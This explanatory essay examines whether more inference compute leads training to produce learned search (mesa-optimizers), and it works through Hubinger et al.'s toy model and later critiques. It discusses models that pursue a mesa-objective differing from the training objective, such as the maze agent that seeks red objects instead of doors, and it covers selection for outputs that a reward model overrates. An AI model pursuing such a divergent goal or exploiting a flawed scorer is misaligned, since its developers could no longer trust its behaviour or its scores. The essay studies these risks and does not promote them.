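# How Growing Inference Compute Changes Which Algorithms AI Models Learn

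## Training, inference and the kinds of algorithm a network can learn

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the network does well on a set of examples or tasks. During inference, the weights stay fixed and people run the network on new inputs. Both stages use computation, or compute. For most of the past decade, AI models improved mainly because developers put more compute into training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes a recent shift toward models that also compute for much longer during inference.

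How developers divide compute between training and inference may affect what kind of algorithm a network learns. The network might store many ready-made responses, or it might learn a procedure that works out each answer by comparing possibilities. AI safety researchers care about the difference because a system that compares possibilities needs a standard to compare them by, and that standard may differ from the one its developers intended.

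### From weights to written reasoning

A network consists of layers, each of which multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, adds an offset, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to every entry of the result (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI safety*). Running an input through all the layers once is called a forward pass. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, alternates these layers with attention layers, which mix information between positions in a text.

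Training usually works by gradient descent. The training program measures the network's error on a batch of examples, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and changes each weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this many times. A language model's first and longest training stage is pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from the internet and other sources.

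A trained language model writes one token at a time. A forward pass gives a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the longer text through the network again. A 500-token answer therefore takes about 500 forward passes, and each pass can use the tokens produced by earlier passes. Reasoning models use this by writing a chain of thought, which is working text that comes before the answer. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning immediately gave the wrong answer, a sugar cube. A reasoning model wrote out what each line implied, proposed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, checked them against the clues, and chose the coffee bean.

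Developers strengthen this behavior with reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the result. The model generates several complete attempts at a problem, called rollouts, and a checker scores them. Training then makes the tokens in the successful rollouts more probable. When the reward depends only on the final answer, the text before it can take any form, as long as it leads to correct answers more often.

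### What each stage costs

Two rules of thumb cover most of the arithmetic. The unit is the floating point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. The parameters are roughly the same as the weights.

- Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- Inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

Both rules come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). The 2 is there because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The 6 also includes the backward pass, the calculation that gradient descent needs. *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-writing model, explains that the backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass because it computes gradients for both the weights and each layer's inputs. This adds four operations to the forward pass's two. *Estimation*, the methods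 page of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI compute, uses the same formula, multiplied by the number of times the training goes through the data.

Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, so only some of their parameters are active for that token. In an example from *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a layer has 128 blocks of weights, called experts, and each token uses four of them. Only those four experts and the parts that every token shares count toward the compute for that token. Training such a model also takes 6 operations per active parameter.

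Training a model with 100 billion parameters, all active, on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A 500-token answer takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP, so training used some 60 billion times as much compute as that answer. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the ratio falls to about 600 million. The parameter count cancels out, so the ratio is three times the number of training tokens divided by the number of inference tokens. Reinforcement learning complicates the calculation a little, because the model has to generate rollouts before any update, and each rollout token takes as much compute as a token generated at inference.

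The inference rule underestimates the compute needed for very long texts, since attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. Kaplan and colleagues left this term out because their models read only about 1,000 tokens at a time. By their formula, these comparisons take as much compute as the rest of the forward pass once the text is 12 times as long as the model's width (the length of the list of numbers it keeps for each token). For a width of 8,192, that happens at roughly 98,000 tokens, a length that matters for long reasoning. The effect of text length varies among newer designs. According to a September 2026 item in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the wait for a first token grew with the square of the input length for GPT-5.6 but almost in proportion to it for Claude 5.

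### What it means for training to select an algorithm

Gradient descent trains a network using a score that depends only on the network's outputs. If two settings of the weights produce the same outputs on all the training examples, they get the same score, even if they compute those outputs differently. Researchers are therefore using a metaphor when they say, as they often do, that training selects an algorithm.

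Suppose a network learns to walk through one particular maze on a 30-by-30 grid, with a reward for reaching a goal on the outer edge. The correct path passes twenty forks with two branches each. The network could store the twenty correct turns. It could instead learn a rule of thumb that works in many mazes without planning a route, such as always following the left-hand wall. Or it could read a map of the maze and search for a path by listing the squares it can reach in one step, then in two steps, and so on until it finds the goal, and then tracing the path back.

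All three procedures earn the full reward, and their results differ only if the maze changes. If a wall is moved across the path, the stored route fails but the other two procedures still work. If the goal is moved to the middle, among walls that don't connect to the outer ones, the wall-follower can circle forever. The path search handles both changes, but it may have to visit most of the 900 squares first, whereas the stored route needs one lookup per fork.

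Real networks show the same ambiguity on tasks small enough for researchers to work out how the network solves them. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add numbers modulo 59, which is like telling the time on a clock with 59 hours. The networks they examined most closely placed the numbers around a circle. One with ordinary attention then added the two angles, as if turning a clock hand. Another, whose attention the researchers had held constant, took the midpoint between the two numbers and found which slice of the disc it fell in. A weakness of this second method helped the researchers identify it. When two numbers sit almost opposite each other, their midpoint lands near the center, where all the slices meet, and the network's score for the right answer drops. Changing the network's width and the strength of its attention produced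 abrupt switches between the two methods.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) later examined both kinds of network and found that, despite their low-level differences, they share one abstract method, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. Whether two networks run "the same algorithm" therefore depends partly on how finely one describes them, and so does the distinction between a heuristic and a search. A network may also contain more than one solution. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) cites earlier work in which a sparse subnetwork that generalized coexisted with a dense one that had memorized the examples.

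Limits on compute partly determine which procedure a network learns when several score equally well. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so a search that visits hundreds of squares one after another may not fit, however well it would score. Among the procedures that fit, an elaborate one takes no more compute than a simple one in a standard network, because every pass takes the same compute for a text of given length. Developers who want to favor quick procedures have to add a penalty, for example on the length of the chain of thought.

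Which algorithm a network learns also depends on whether training can reach it, which *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls reachability. Gradient descent moves in small steps, each of which normally has to reduce the error. A path search with half its parts missing may be no better than guessing, so gradient descent may have no way to build the complete version gradually. It can, however, improve a stored route one fork at a time.

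Then there is simplicity. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses how gradient descent favors some perfect fits over others, often smoother or simpler ones, although nobody designed it to. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model this preference as data compression. Their idealized learner chooses the predictor p with the smallest total

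L(p) + n × D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits it takes to describe the predictor, n is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the number of extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions cost. Suppose a better predictor takes 10,000 more bits to describe and saves a tenth of a bit per example. It wins once there are more than 100,000 examples. In tests with colored handwritten digits, where color offered an easy but unreliable clue, the cues that networks relied on shifted with the amount of data along the path the theory predicts. That is evidence about shortcuts in a small visual task, and the step from there to search procedures is an extrapolation.

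In the maze example, a preference for simplicity can favor either memorizing the turns or searching for a path. One short maze requires storing only twenty turns. For a thousand different mazes of the same size, the network would need to store 20,000 turns, while the description of a path search would stay as short as before. Hubinger and colleagues note that even a single maze could favor search if it were long enough and the pressure for short descriptions were strong enough. The strength of that pressure also depends on the training method. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyzes simple two-layer networks in which ordinary gradient descent learns the patterns in the data one by one, the strongest first. With an idealized version of Muon, a newer training method, the networks learn all the patterns at the same speed and so lose this preference for simple solutions.

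### Direct and amortized optimization

The AI researcher Beren Millidge gave the contrast between stored responses and search a more general form. Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation*, separates two ways of arriving at a good answer. A direct optimizer meets a new problem x and looks, there and then, for the answer a that scores best:

answer = the a that maximizes score(x, a)

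An amortized optimizer does its expensive work beforehand. Training fits a function f to many pairs of problems and good solutions, and a new problem then costs one evaluation:

answer = f(x)

The term "amortized" comes from accounting. Building f takes a lot of computation, but that computation is spread over every later use. In the maze, the path search is direct, while the stored route and the wall-following rule are amortized.

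Direct and amortized optimizers respond differently to extra resources. With unlimited compute, a direct optimizer would find the best answer to the problem. An amortized optimizer would learn the best possible model of the solutions in its training data, which would fall short of the best answer if those solutions were mediocre. In Millidge's chess example, a tree-search program needs only the rules and a great deal of compute, whereas an amortized player has to see millions of games. He thinks this difference matters for safety. An amortized system's behavior on unfamiliar inputs depends on how its learned function generalizes, and he expects it to stay fairly close to past behavior. A direct optimizer with enough compute can act in ways unlike anything it did before.

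Practical systems often combine the two. AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind, and EfficientZero, a later game-playing system, both use learned networks to guide a search through possible moves. One learned function suggests promising moves to look at first, and another estimates how good a position is, so the program need not play every line out to the end. A maze-solver could similarly learn to estimate the distance to the goal and first explore the squares that seem closest to it. How much evaluation of alternatives counts as search is therefore a matter of degree, and *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* (2023), another writer's summary of the post, treats the two kinds as ends of a spectrum. A reader of the summary objected that a language model which always outputs its most probable token also takes a maximum over options. That is true, but the model only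 compares scores that a single pass has already produced, without working out where any option would lead.

For language models, it also matters whether an optimizer would run within a single forward pass or across many linked passes, a distinction Millidge draws. As a possible early case of the first, he mentions the finding that language models can solve linear regression problems given in their input, perhaps by running something like gradient descent inside their layers. He thought powerful search would be hard to fit into a single pass, because its length is fixed. This limit is looser across passes, because each pass can hand intermediate results to the next through the tokens it writes. He thought such an optimizer would probably be hard to form in ordinary text generation, where it might have to hide extra information in the wording. A scratchpad, however, is meant to carry information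 forward, and he saw chain-of-thought prompting as drawing out a very basic form of direct optimization. Reasoning models have since made that a main use of inference compute.

### Mesa-optimizers and their objectives

Hubinger and colleagues introduced terms for the case in which training produces a direct optimizer. They define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent fits this definition because it searches through settings of the weights. They call it the base optimizer, and they call the score it improves the base objective. If the model it produces is also an optimizer, that model is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective its own search uses is the mesa-objective. "Mesa" comes from a Greek word that they give as the opposite of "meta", because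 the model's optimization happens one level below training.

The definition concerns what happens inside a system. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for anything; its designer did the searching. Similarly, a network can earn a high reward without representing reward, or any other goal, in its weights. The term "mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network when it runs a search, not to a smaller agent inside it.

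A mesa-objective can differ from the base objective because training rewards only results. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that learns to find the door in a series of mazes where every door happens to be red. In those mazes, searching for doors and searching for red things earn identical rewards. If the agent learned to search for red things, then in a maze with blue doors and other red objects it will navigate competently to the wrong object. An agent that had memorized a route would more likely get lost.

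The definition is imprecise. Hubinger told the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimization is "notoriously difficult to define", and the 2019 paper leaves open whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent goal. The paper also argues that as long as training uses vastly more compute than running the model, training should mostly produce networks of heuristics. Reasoning models have changed how much compute goes to each. Does more inference compute lead training to select models that search for answers themselves, instead of models that apply heuristics learned in advance? If so, does that search serve an objective of the model's own, which could differ from the training objective?

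## The argument that dominant training compute favors heuristics over search

Hubinger and colleagues based their prediction about heuristics on where optimization happens: during training, or while the trained model runs. Their argument has five steps:

1. To perform consistently at a given level, a system needs some minimum amount of optimization power.
2. Training can supply that power by selecting a highly tuned model, or the model can supply it at run time by selecting highly tuned actions.
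3. For many models, developers spend vastly more compute on training than on running the model.
4. It is therefore generally better for training to do most of the optimization.
5. The result will be a network of tuned heuristics, not a mesa-optimizer.

They measure optimization power in bits, an idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Measuring Optimization Power*. The measure compares the number of options at least as good as the one the optimizer found with the number of all options:

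optimization power = log₂(all options ÷ options at least as good as the one found)

Each bit of optimization halves the number of remaining possibilities. The maze with twenty two-way forks has about a million possible routes (2²⁰), so finding the only correct one takes 20 bits. The figure is the same whether the system tries every route or reads the answer off a sign, because bits measure how small a target the optimizer hit, not how much compute it used.

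Bits are much harder to count for gradient descent. A reader of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of this part of the paper, asked how many times gradient descent halves its search space. Another reader suggested taking the fraction of all weight settings with error as low as the trained network's, then counting how many halvings would shrink the whole space to that fraction. This defines the number, but nobody can survey a space with billions of dimensions to find it.

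Step 4 follows from step 3 only if training can also produce each bit with less compute than a search at run time, because compute and bits are different quantities. The 100-billion-parameter model described earlier used some 60 billion times as much compute in training as in a 500-token answer. If training and search both worked by blind guessing, that advantage would give training only about 36 bits more than search, the number of doublings it takes to get from 1 to 60 billion. Gradient descent does far better, because it calculates a useful direction for every weight at every step.

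The paper names exceptions. In Go, chess and shogi, the best programs of 2019 combined learned heuristics with a hand-written tree search. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network without the hand-written search would plausibly have to learn something like tree search to play chess well. A forum commenter disagreed, and expected that a large enough bundle of heuristics could play well with enough training. One of the paper's authors replied that without its tree search, AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, was no longer superhuman but still played at about International Master level.

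Another reader proposed a game in which heuristics seem useless. Two players take turns adding the letter A or B to a string, and after each turn a standard scrambling function (SHA-256) replaces the string with a new one. After ten turns, the first bit of the string decides the winner. A player can try every continuation, but there is no known pattern that would let the player learn a shortcut. The first commenter agreed and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but could not yet define "realistic". Step 4 is therefore most plausible for tasks with regularities that training can find in advance.

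### The toy model

Hubinger and colleagues also offer a simple mathematical model. They introduced it to show why diverse tasks favor search, but it can also be used to check the argument about compute. It has four quantities:

- N is the number of distinct tasks, each of which needs a completely different policy (a rule for choosing actions).
- P is the total optimization power of training, in bits. They take it to be roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
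- x is the optimization power, in bits, that the model's own search applies to each task.
- f(x) is the number of training bits it takes to produce a model that can do x bits of search.

Training spends f(x) bits on building the search. It has P − f(x) bits left for tuning the model's responses directly, and it has to divide these among N tasks. The search runs on one task at a time, so each task gets all x bits of it. If training picks the x that gives each task the most optimization in total, then

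x* = argmax [(P − f(x))/N + x]

where argmax means the value of x that makes the expression in brackets largest.

To solve this, consider adding one more bit of search. Each task gains one bit. The extra search costs f′(x) training bits, where f′ is the slope of f, so each task loses f′(x)/N bits of direct tuning. When the slope increases with x, the best amount of search is where the gain and the loss are equal:

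f′(x*) = N

P isn't in this equation because it adds P/N bits to every task however much the model searches. A thousand times more training therefore raises the total without changing the best x. Search is worthwhile as long as the number of tasks is greater than the number of training bits lost by adding one more bit of search.

P matters only when it is too small for training to produce the search, since f(x) can't exceed P. In that case more training leads to more search, the opposite of what the informal argument predicts. Inference compute appears only in a footnote, where x has some maximum because the learned algorithm can use only limited computation. The model doesn't depend on the ratio of training compute to inference compute, so it supports the informal argument less than it first seems to.

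As a made-up example, let P be 1,000,000 bits and let f(x) = 1000x, so that each bit of search takes 1,000 training bits. The table shows how much optimization each task receives if the model uses all the search its cap allows.

| Number of tasks | No search | Cap of 20 bits | Cap of 200 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 118 | 280 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 9,820 | 8,200 |

With 10,000 tasks and a cap of 20, training uses 20,000 bits on the search. The remaining 980,000 give each task 98 bits, and the search adds 20, for a total of 118. With 100 tasks, any amount of search lowers the total, so training should produce pure heuristics however much inference compute is available. Doubling P in the first row gives each task 200 bits without search, 218 at the lower cap and 380 at the higher one, so search still adds 18 and 180 bits.

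One change to f partly restores the informal argument. Suppose that search is useless until training has built most of its parts, which uses 500,000 bits before the first bit of search. With 10,000 tasks and a cap of 20 bits, each task now gets 68 bits, fewer than the 100 it would get without search. With a cap of 200, each task gets 230, and the break-even cap is about 56. Under this assumption, a small inference budget does lead to heuristics, and a larger one can make training favor search. The outcome still depends on how much search the inference budget allows for each task, not on how that budget compares with the training budget.

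### How many bits extra compute buys

A search that guesses blindly has to try about 2ˣ candidates to achieve x bits, so raising the cap on x by one bit doubles the compute needed. A millionfold increase in inference compute therefore adds about 20 bits to the cap. In the example with 10,000 tasks and no start-up cost, the cap would rise from 20 to 40 bits and the total from 118 to 136 bits. Going from the 20-bit cap to the 200-bit cap would take about 10⁵⁴ times as much compute.

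Best-of-n sampling, in which a program draws n answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score, runs into the same limit. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, studied how far this moves the distribution of answers away from the model's original one. They measured the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is also in bits if one uses logarithms to base 2. They proved that, in natural-log units, it is at most

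log n − (n − 1)/n

For a million samples, the formula gives about 18.5 bits. The true figure can be much lower, although earlier papers treated the formula as exact. For example, if a model has only two possible answers and gives each half the time, selecting the better one amounts to at most one bit, however many samples the program draws.

On easy tasks, extra samples soon stop helping. In *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026), a model wrote code that had to be correct and faster than a reference. One attempt succeeded 53.3% of the time, and the best of 16 succeeded 99.9% of the time. A model that succeeds on about half its attempts is only about one bit short of success, so samples beyond the first few add very little.

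The quality of the best answer also grows slowly. The forum essay *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* proves that, for a broad class of distributions, the expected quality of the best of n proposals grows no faster than the logarithm of n. If quality follows a bell curve, it grows only as fast as the square root of that logarithm. Sampling can do better when exceptional proposals are common enough and the system can reliably recognize them. The essay also discusses tree search, where the number of positions multiplies with each move. If every position has 30 possible moves, searching a million positions covers about four moves ahead. If learned heuristics cut the 30 moves to three, a million positions cover between 12 and 13 moves.

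Search needs far fewer model calls when it can check partial answers. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, analyzed a model that writes a random string of D bits when only one string is correct. Generating whole strings until one is correct takes 2ᴰ × D calls to the model on average. A perfect checker can tell after each bit whether the string can still be completed correctly, and using one reduces the average to 2D calls. For a 20-bit string, that is 40 calls instead of about 21 million, and a 200-bit string would take 400. With such a checker, the number of bits search can find grows in proportion to compute, so a modest increase in inference compute could raise the cap a great deal.

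Good checkers aren't always available. Botta and colleagues also prove that some generation tasks are NP-hard, meaning no efficient method is known for them, even though checking a finished answer is easy. One such task is choosing items whose weights add up to an exact total. A perfect checker of partial answers would have to determine whether the remaining items can still make up the total, which is much the same problem.

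*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) found that even with an imperfect checker, a method that sometimes backtracks can be exponentially faster than naive sampling while limiting how much the checker's errors build up. But a wider search gives those errors more chances to affect the choice. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) studies this in beam search, which keeps several partial answers and extends the best-scoring ones. When scores are noisy, the highest one often belongs to an answer that the scorer overrated, and this gets worse as the number of candidates grows. How far longer inference raises the cap therefore depends mostly on how well the model can judge unfinished work.

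### The paper's other factors

Besides the diversity of tasks, Hubinger and colleagues discuss several features of training that could make learned search more or less likely. A preference for simplicity can favor search because, as in the maze example, a search can serve as a compressed version of many stored answers. Compression helps most when the details of a task vary but one general strategy works throughout, as in chess. It doesn't help a classifier that has to learn random labels. A penalty on running time instead favors heuristics, because it rewards doing the work in advance. Hubinger and colleagues speculate that neither the smallest nor the shallowest logic circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer.

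The thousand mazes from earlier show the trade-off. Suppose that training adds a penalty of a for each item the network stores and b for each step it takes at run time, and that a path search takes as much room as 500 stored turns. The two solutions then cost

- stored routes: 20,000a + 20b
- path search: 500a + 900b

The path search is cheaper as long as a step costs less than about 22 times as much as a stored item. Allowing longer inference amounts to lowering b. It doesn't make the search any shorter to describe, but it lets training select short procedures that take a long time to run. Developers who penalize long chains of thought raise b again. (Whether pressure for efficiency rules out learned search altogether is a separate dispute.)

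The compression argument is informal, and no one has proved that a mesa-optimizer is simpler than the alternatives. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Abram Demski responds to the opposite claim, that a mesa-optimizer must be more complex because it needs other parts on top of its world model. He replies that nobody knows how to establish such a bound. Without formal tools for comparing their complexity, the claim that search is simpler is also an intuition, though the maze example makes it reasonable for very diverse tasks.

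Statefulness, the ability to save information and use it later, favors search. It lets a model store intermediate results and continue a computation beyond a single output, which weakens the implicit time penalty. The paper's example was a recurrent network, which passes its internal state from one time step to the next. A chain of thought similarly lets a transformer carry intermediate results from one pass to the next. This is probably the clearest difference between reasoning models and the systems Hubinger and colleagues had in mind. Extra tokens would matter much less if each pass had to start from scratch.

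Longer inference has a less clear effect on reachability, meaning whether gradient descent can build a search gradually. Even a crude search can help in written reasoning, because a model that sometimes tries a second approach or notices a wrong answer will solve a few more problems than one that never does. Reinforcement learning can then build on those gains. But when a single reward arrives after tens of thousands of tokens, it carries little information about which of them helped. The 2019 paper contains no evidence on either effect.

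Hard-coded search, in which a program outside the network generates and compares candidates, is the one factor that pushes toward heuristics when developers use more inference compute. It makes learning to search less useful to the network. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) surveys methods of this kind for language models. Whether more inference compute favors learned search therefore depends on whether the model or the outside program controls it. A long chain of thought gives the model more room to search, while best-of-n sampling only gives the outside program more candidates to compare.

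Some systems combine a stateful network with outside search. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) uses a network with fixed weights that repeatedly updates a hidden state. An outside program restarts the network many times, sometimes with part of an earlier prediction tentatively filled in and sometimes with the problem restated in an equivalent form. Each run produces a candidate answer. The network could still learn to search within each run, but the program tries the different starting points.

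The toy model can't represent this substitution. If hard-coded search adds h bits to every task, the total becomes (P − f(x))/N + x + h, and the best x stays the same. Hard-coded search replaces inner search only if extra bits become less valuable as a task accumulates them, or if both kinds of search draw on the same limited compute. The model leaves out both possibilities because it adds all the bits together.

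### Whether the bits add up

Adding P and x assumes that a bit from training is worth as much as a bit from search, and that having one doesn't affect the value of the other. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a reason to doubt the first assumption. They improved language models' answers against a learned score, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and used KL divergence to measure how far each method had moved the model. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than sampling for a comparable improvement. Some of its changes have nothing to do with the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can matter a lot. They concluded that KL shouldn't be used to compare how much different methods optimize. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also reports that reinforcement learning uses much more KL than best-of-n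 sampling.

The same experiments show that more optimization can make answers worse. Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" model in place of human judges and trained smaller models to imitate its scores. For best-of-n sampling against one of these imitations, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score rises until d = α/(2β) and then falls, because selection increasingly favors answers that the imitation overrates. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, fitted a newer law to similar experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and found that it closely resembled choosing among random draws with a noisy judge. Extra written reasoning can also do harm. A 2025 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes tasks, such as simple counting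 questions with distracting details, on which models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer.

*Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (Wang and Ying, November 2026) directly tested whether gains from training and search add up in image generators. It compared a model's scores before and after reinforcement learning on hard prompts such as "two flamingos and five pink rabbits". With one image per prompt, the trained model scored 0.235 and the original 0.180. With the best of 32 images, the two were almost equal, and with the best of 128 the original was ahead, 0.685 to 0.666. Training had improved the typical image but made excellent images rarer or less good, and a large search depends on finding those excellent images.

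This reversal doesn't always happen. On a test of general image preferences, Wang and Ying found that the gain from training stayed about the same regardless of the number of samples. On a test of drawing text correctly, the gain shrank with more samples but didn't disappear. They also changed the training objective to reward the best image in a group as well as the average one. On the hard prompts, the resulting model scored 0.229 with one image and 0.700 with 128, both higher than the original's scores.

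Results from other fields are similarly mixed. *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a robot-control model that sampled eight possible actions and carried out the one that a learned critic rated highest. This brought the first version trained with reinforcement learning nearly up to the level of the second, but it made the second and third versions worse. Sampling also helps little when a model almost never produces a good attempt. In *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter coding model gained little from repeated attempts at computer tasks, but gained much more from them after training on examples of such work.

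All of these experiments used sampling outside the network, so they are only indirect evidence about search that a network learns to do internally. Still, they give reason to doubt that P and x are independent. Training can make search more valuable by supplying better candidates, or less valuable by making the candidates alike. A more realistic model would need a term for this interaction. The best x would then depend on P, and whether it rises or falls as P grows would vary with the task and the training objective.

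### Whether tasks share anything

The toy model's strongest assumption is that every task needs a completely different policy. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that N is vague, because one can divide an environment into tasks at different levels. For example, two mazes may require completely different turns even though walls work the same way in both. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* cited GPT-2, a 2019 language model that did well on many tasks with the single policy of predicting text. The commenter argued that as the number of tasks grows, it can be worth devoting more resources to what they share.

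Adding a small amount of sharing to the model changes its result considerably. Let a fraction s of the tuning help every task in full, and let the rest be divided among the tasks as before. Each task then receives

(P − f(x)) × [s + (1 − s)/N] + x

and the condition for the best amount of search becomes

f′(x*) = N / [1 + s(N − 1)]

With s = 0, this is the original result. With s = 1% and 10,000 tasks, the right-hand side falls from 10,000 to about 99. Each bit of search in the worked example uses up 1,000 training bits, so search now leaves each task with fewer bits, about 8,279 with 200 bits of search compared with about 10,099 without it. Adding more tasks doesn't change this, because the right-hand side can never exceed 1/s, which is 100 here. The model's prediction that diversity eventually favors search therefore depends on tasks sharing almost nothing that training can tune directly.

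Sharing could also reduce the training needed to learn search. A search has to identify the options, predict what each would lead to and judge how good the results would be. A commenter doubted that a learned search would do all of this well enough to generalize. Knowledge that many tasks have in common, such as how walls work or how to check a proof, supplies part of what a search needs. In that case f(x) falls as the shared knowledge grows, and the same training that improves the heuristics also makes search easier to learn.

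Hubinger and colleagues assumed that f doesn't depend on N, reasoning that optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same in any environment. A commenter objected that practical search relies on knowledge of its domain. Many problems that are very hard in general become easy when they have a particular structure, but a search has to encode that structure to exploit it. One author agreed that f would vary somewhat, but expected environments to differ mainly in how much optimization they need. The commenter had the opposite intuition. Experiments on in-context learning can test part of this disagreement by varying the number of training tasks and examining what the network learns.

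## Whether selection for efficiency rules out learned search

The toy model lets a network search without penalty until it reaches a compute cap. Some researchers think this is the wrong way to account for compute. They argue that search uses compute inefficiently no matter how much is available, so a model that can compute for longer would learn better heuristics instead. If they are right, growing inference compute does little to favor mesa-optimizers.

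### The case that search wastes compute

Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, objects to the argument that training favors search because a search can be a compressed version of many stored answers. The usual measure of compression is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given behavior, regardless of how long that program runs. Vendrov's extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. Bogosort is probably the shortest sorting program, but it needs about 2 × 10¹⁸ shuffles on average to sort 20 items.

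Human programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. Vendrov thinks this is why search with a simple objective seems so natural to them. Gradient descent works under different limits. In his illustration, a network can take at most 50 sequential steps, with 100 million multiplications and additions per step and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training optimizes the weights to give the best approximate answer within those limits. Any compute or memory used to compare candidates can't be used to run a better policy. He expects the result to be less like a search than people usually assume, and perhaps a diffuse bundle of heuristics.

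Vendrov's argument concerns only search, by which he means evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best. A thermostat doesn't search, because it acts on the difference between the current temperature and a target without considering alternatives. Gradient descent could still favor elaborate versions of this kind of control, so a model that doesn't search might still pursue a goal. Vendrov also makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes, where no shortcut competes with search and a preference for simplicity could favor it. He adds that future training methods might favor compact programs more strongly, for example if slow connections between many computers limited how much information each update could carry.

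Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, made a similar argument with numbers in 2022. He was discussing alignment researcher John Wentworth's suggestion that developers could find the search process inside a trained network and give it a goal of their choosing. Shah doubted that the networks people care about would contain a suitable search. A model with 10¹⁵ operations available can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or even a million, but then most of the work would be in coming up with those plans, so changing the goal used in the final comparison might have little effect.

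Picking one plan out of 10¹⁰⁰ takes about 332 bits of information. Choosing the best of ten generated plans supplies at most 3.3 of those bits, and choosing the best of a million supplies at most 20. Whatever generates the plans therefore has to supply at least 312 bits, even if it generates a million of them.

A few bits can still matter. Another participant in the discussion noted that comparing a hundred or so plans can improve quality by a few standard deviations, as long as the model judges them better than chance. If quality follows a bell curve and the model always picks the best plan, the best of 100 is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. But the same participant, with some deliberate exaggeration, credited most of AlphaGo's success to the options it chooses among. Every move in Go already affects the game, and AlphaGo never has to plan the muscle movements that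 place a stone.

### Brute force and guided search

Wentworth replied that Shah seemed to be picturing only brute-force search, in which a system generates complete candidates and checks each one. *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (Wentworth, 2022) defines general-purpose search more broadly, as a process that takes in a problem from a wide range of possible problems and returns a plan that solves it. His example is a person planning a trip to the grocery store. The person's calendar is nearly full, so they look for a free hour first. There are stores everywhere, so they can choose one later. Frozen food has to go straight home, which favors going at the end of the day. Each step rules out many plans at once and leaves a smaller problem, so the person doesn't have to imagine a thousand complete trips and rank them.

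This can change Shah's arithmetic completely. Suppose a plan consists of 100 decisions with ten options each. There are 10¹⁰⁰ complete plans, but if the decisions don't affect one another, a planner can settle them one at a time by looking at 1,000 options. Real decisions interact, so reducing the search depends on finding parts of the problem that are almost separate. Wentworth thinks most of the work in search goes into breaking the problem down this way. Trying options more or less at random is fine for the small problems that remain.

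A search also needs a way to choose where to look first. Wentworth argues that it can often find one on the spot by relaxing the problem, which means dropping one of its constraints. For example, A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, can search a maze using distance estimates that ignore the walls. For each square it has reached, A* adds the number of steps taken so far to the straight-line distance to the goal, and it explores next from the square with the lowest total. Suppose one square is 5 steps from the start, and the goal is 12 squares east and 5 north of it. The straight-line distance is 13, so the total is 18. Another square is 9 steps from the start, with the goal 3 squares east and 4 north of it. Its total is 9 + 5 = 14, so A* explores from there first. Ignoring the walls can make the estimate too low but never too high, so A* still finds a shortest path.

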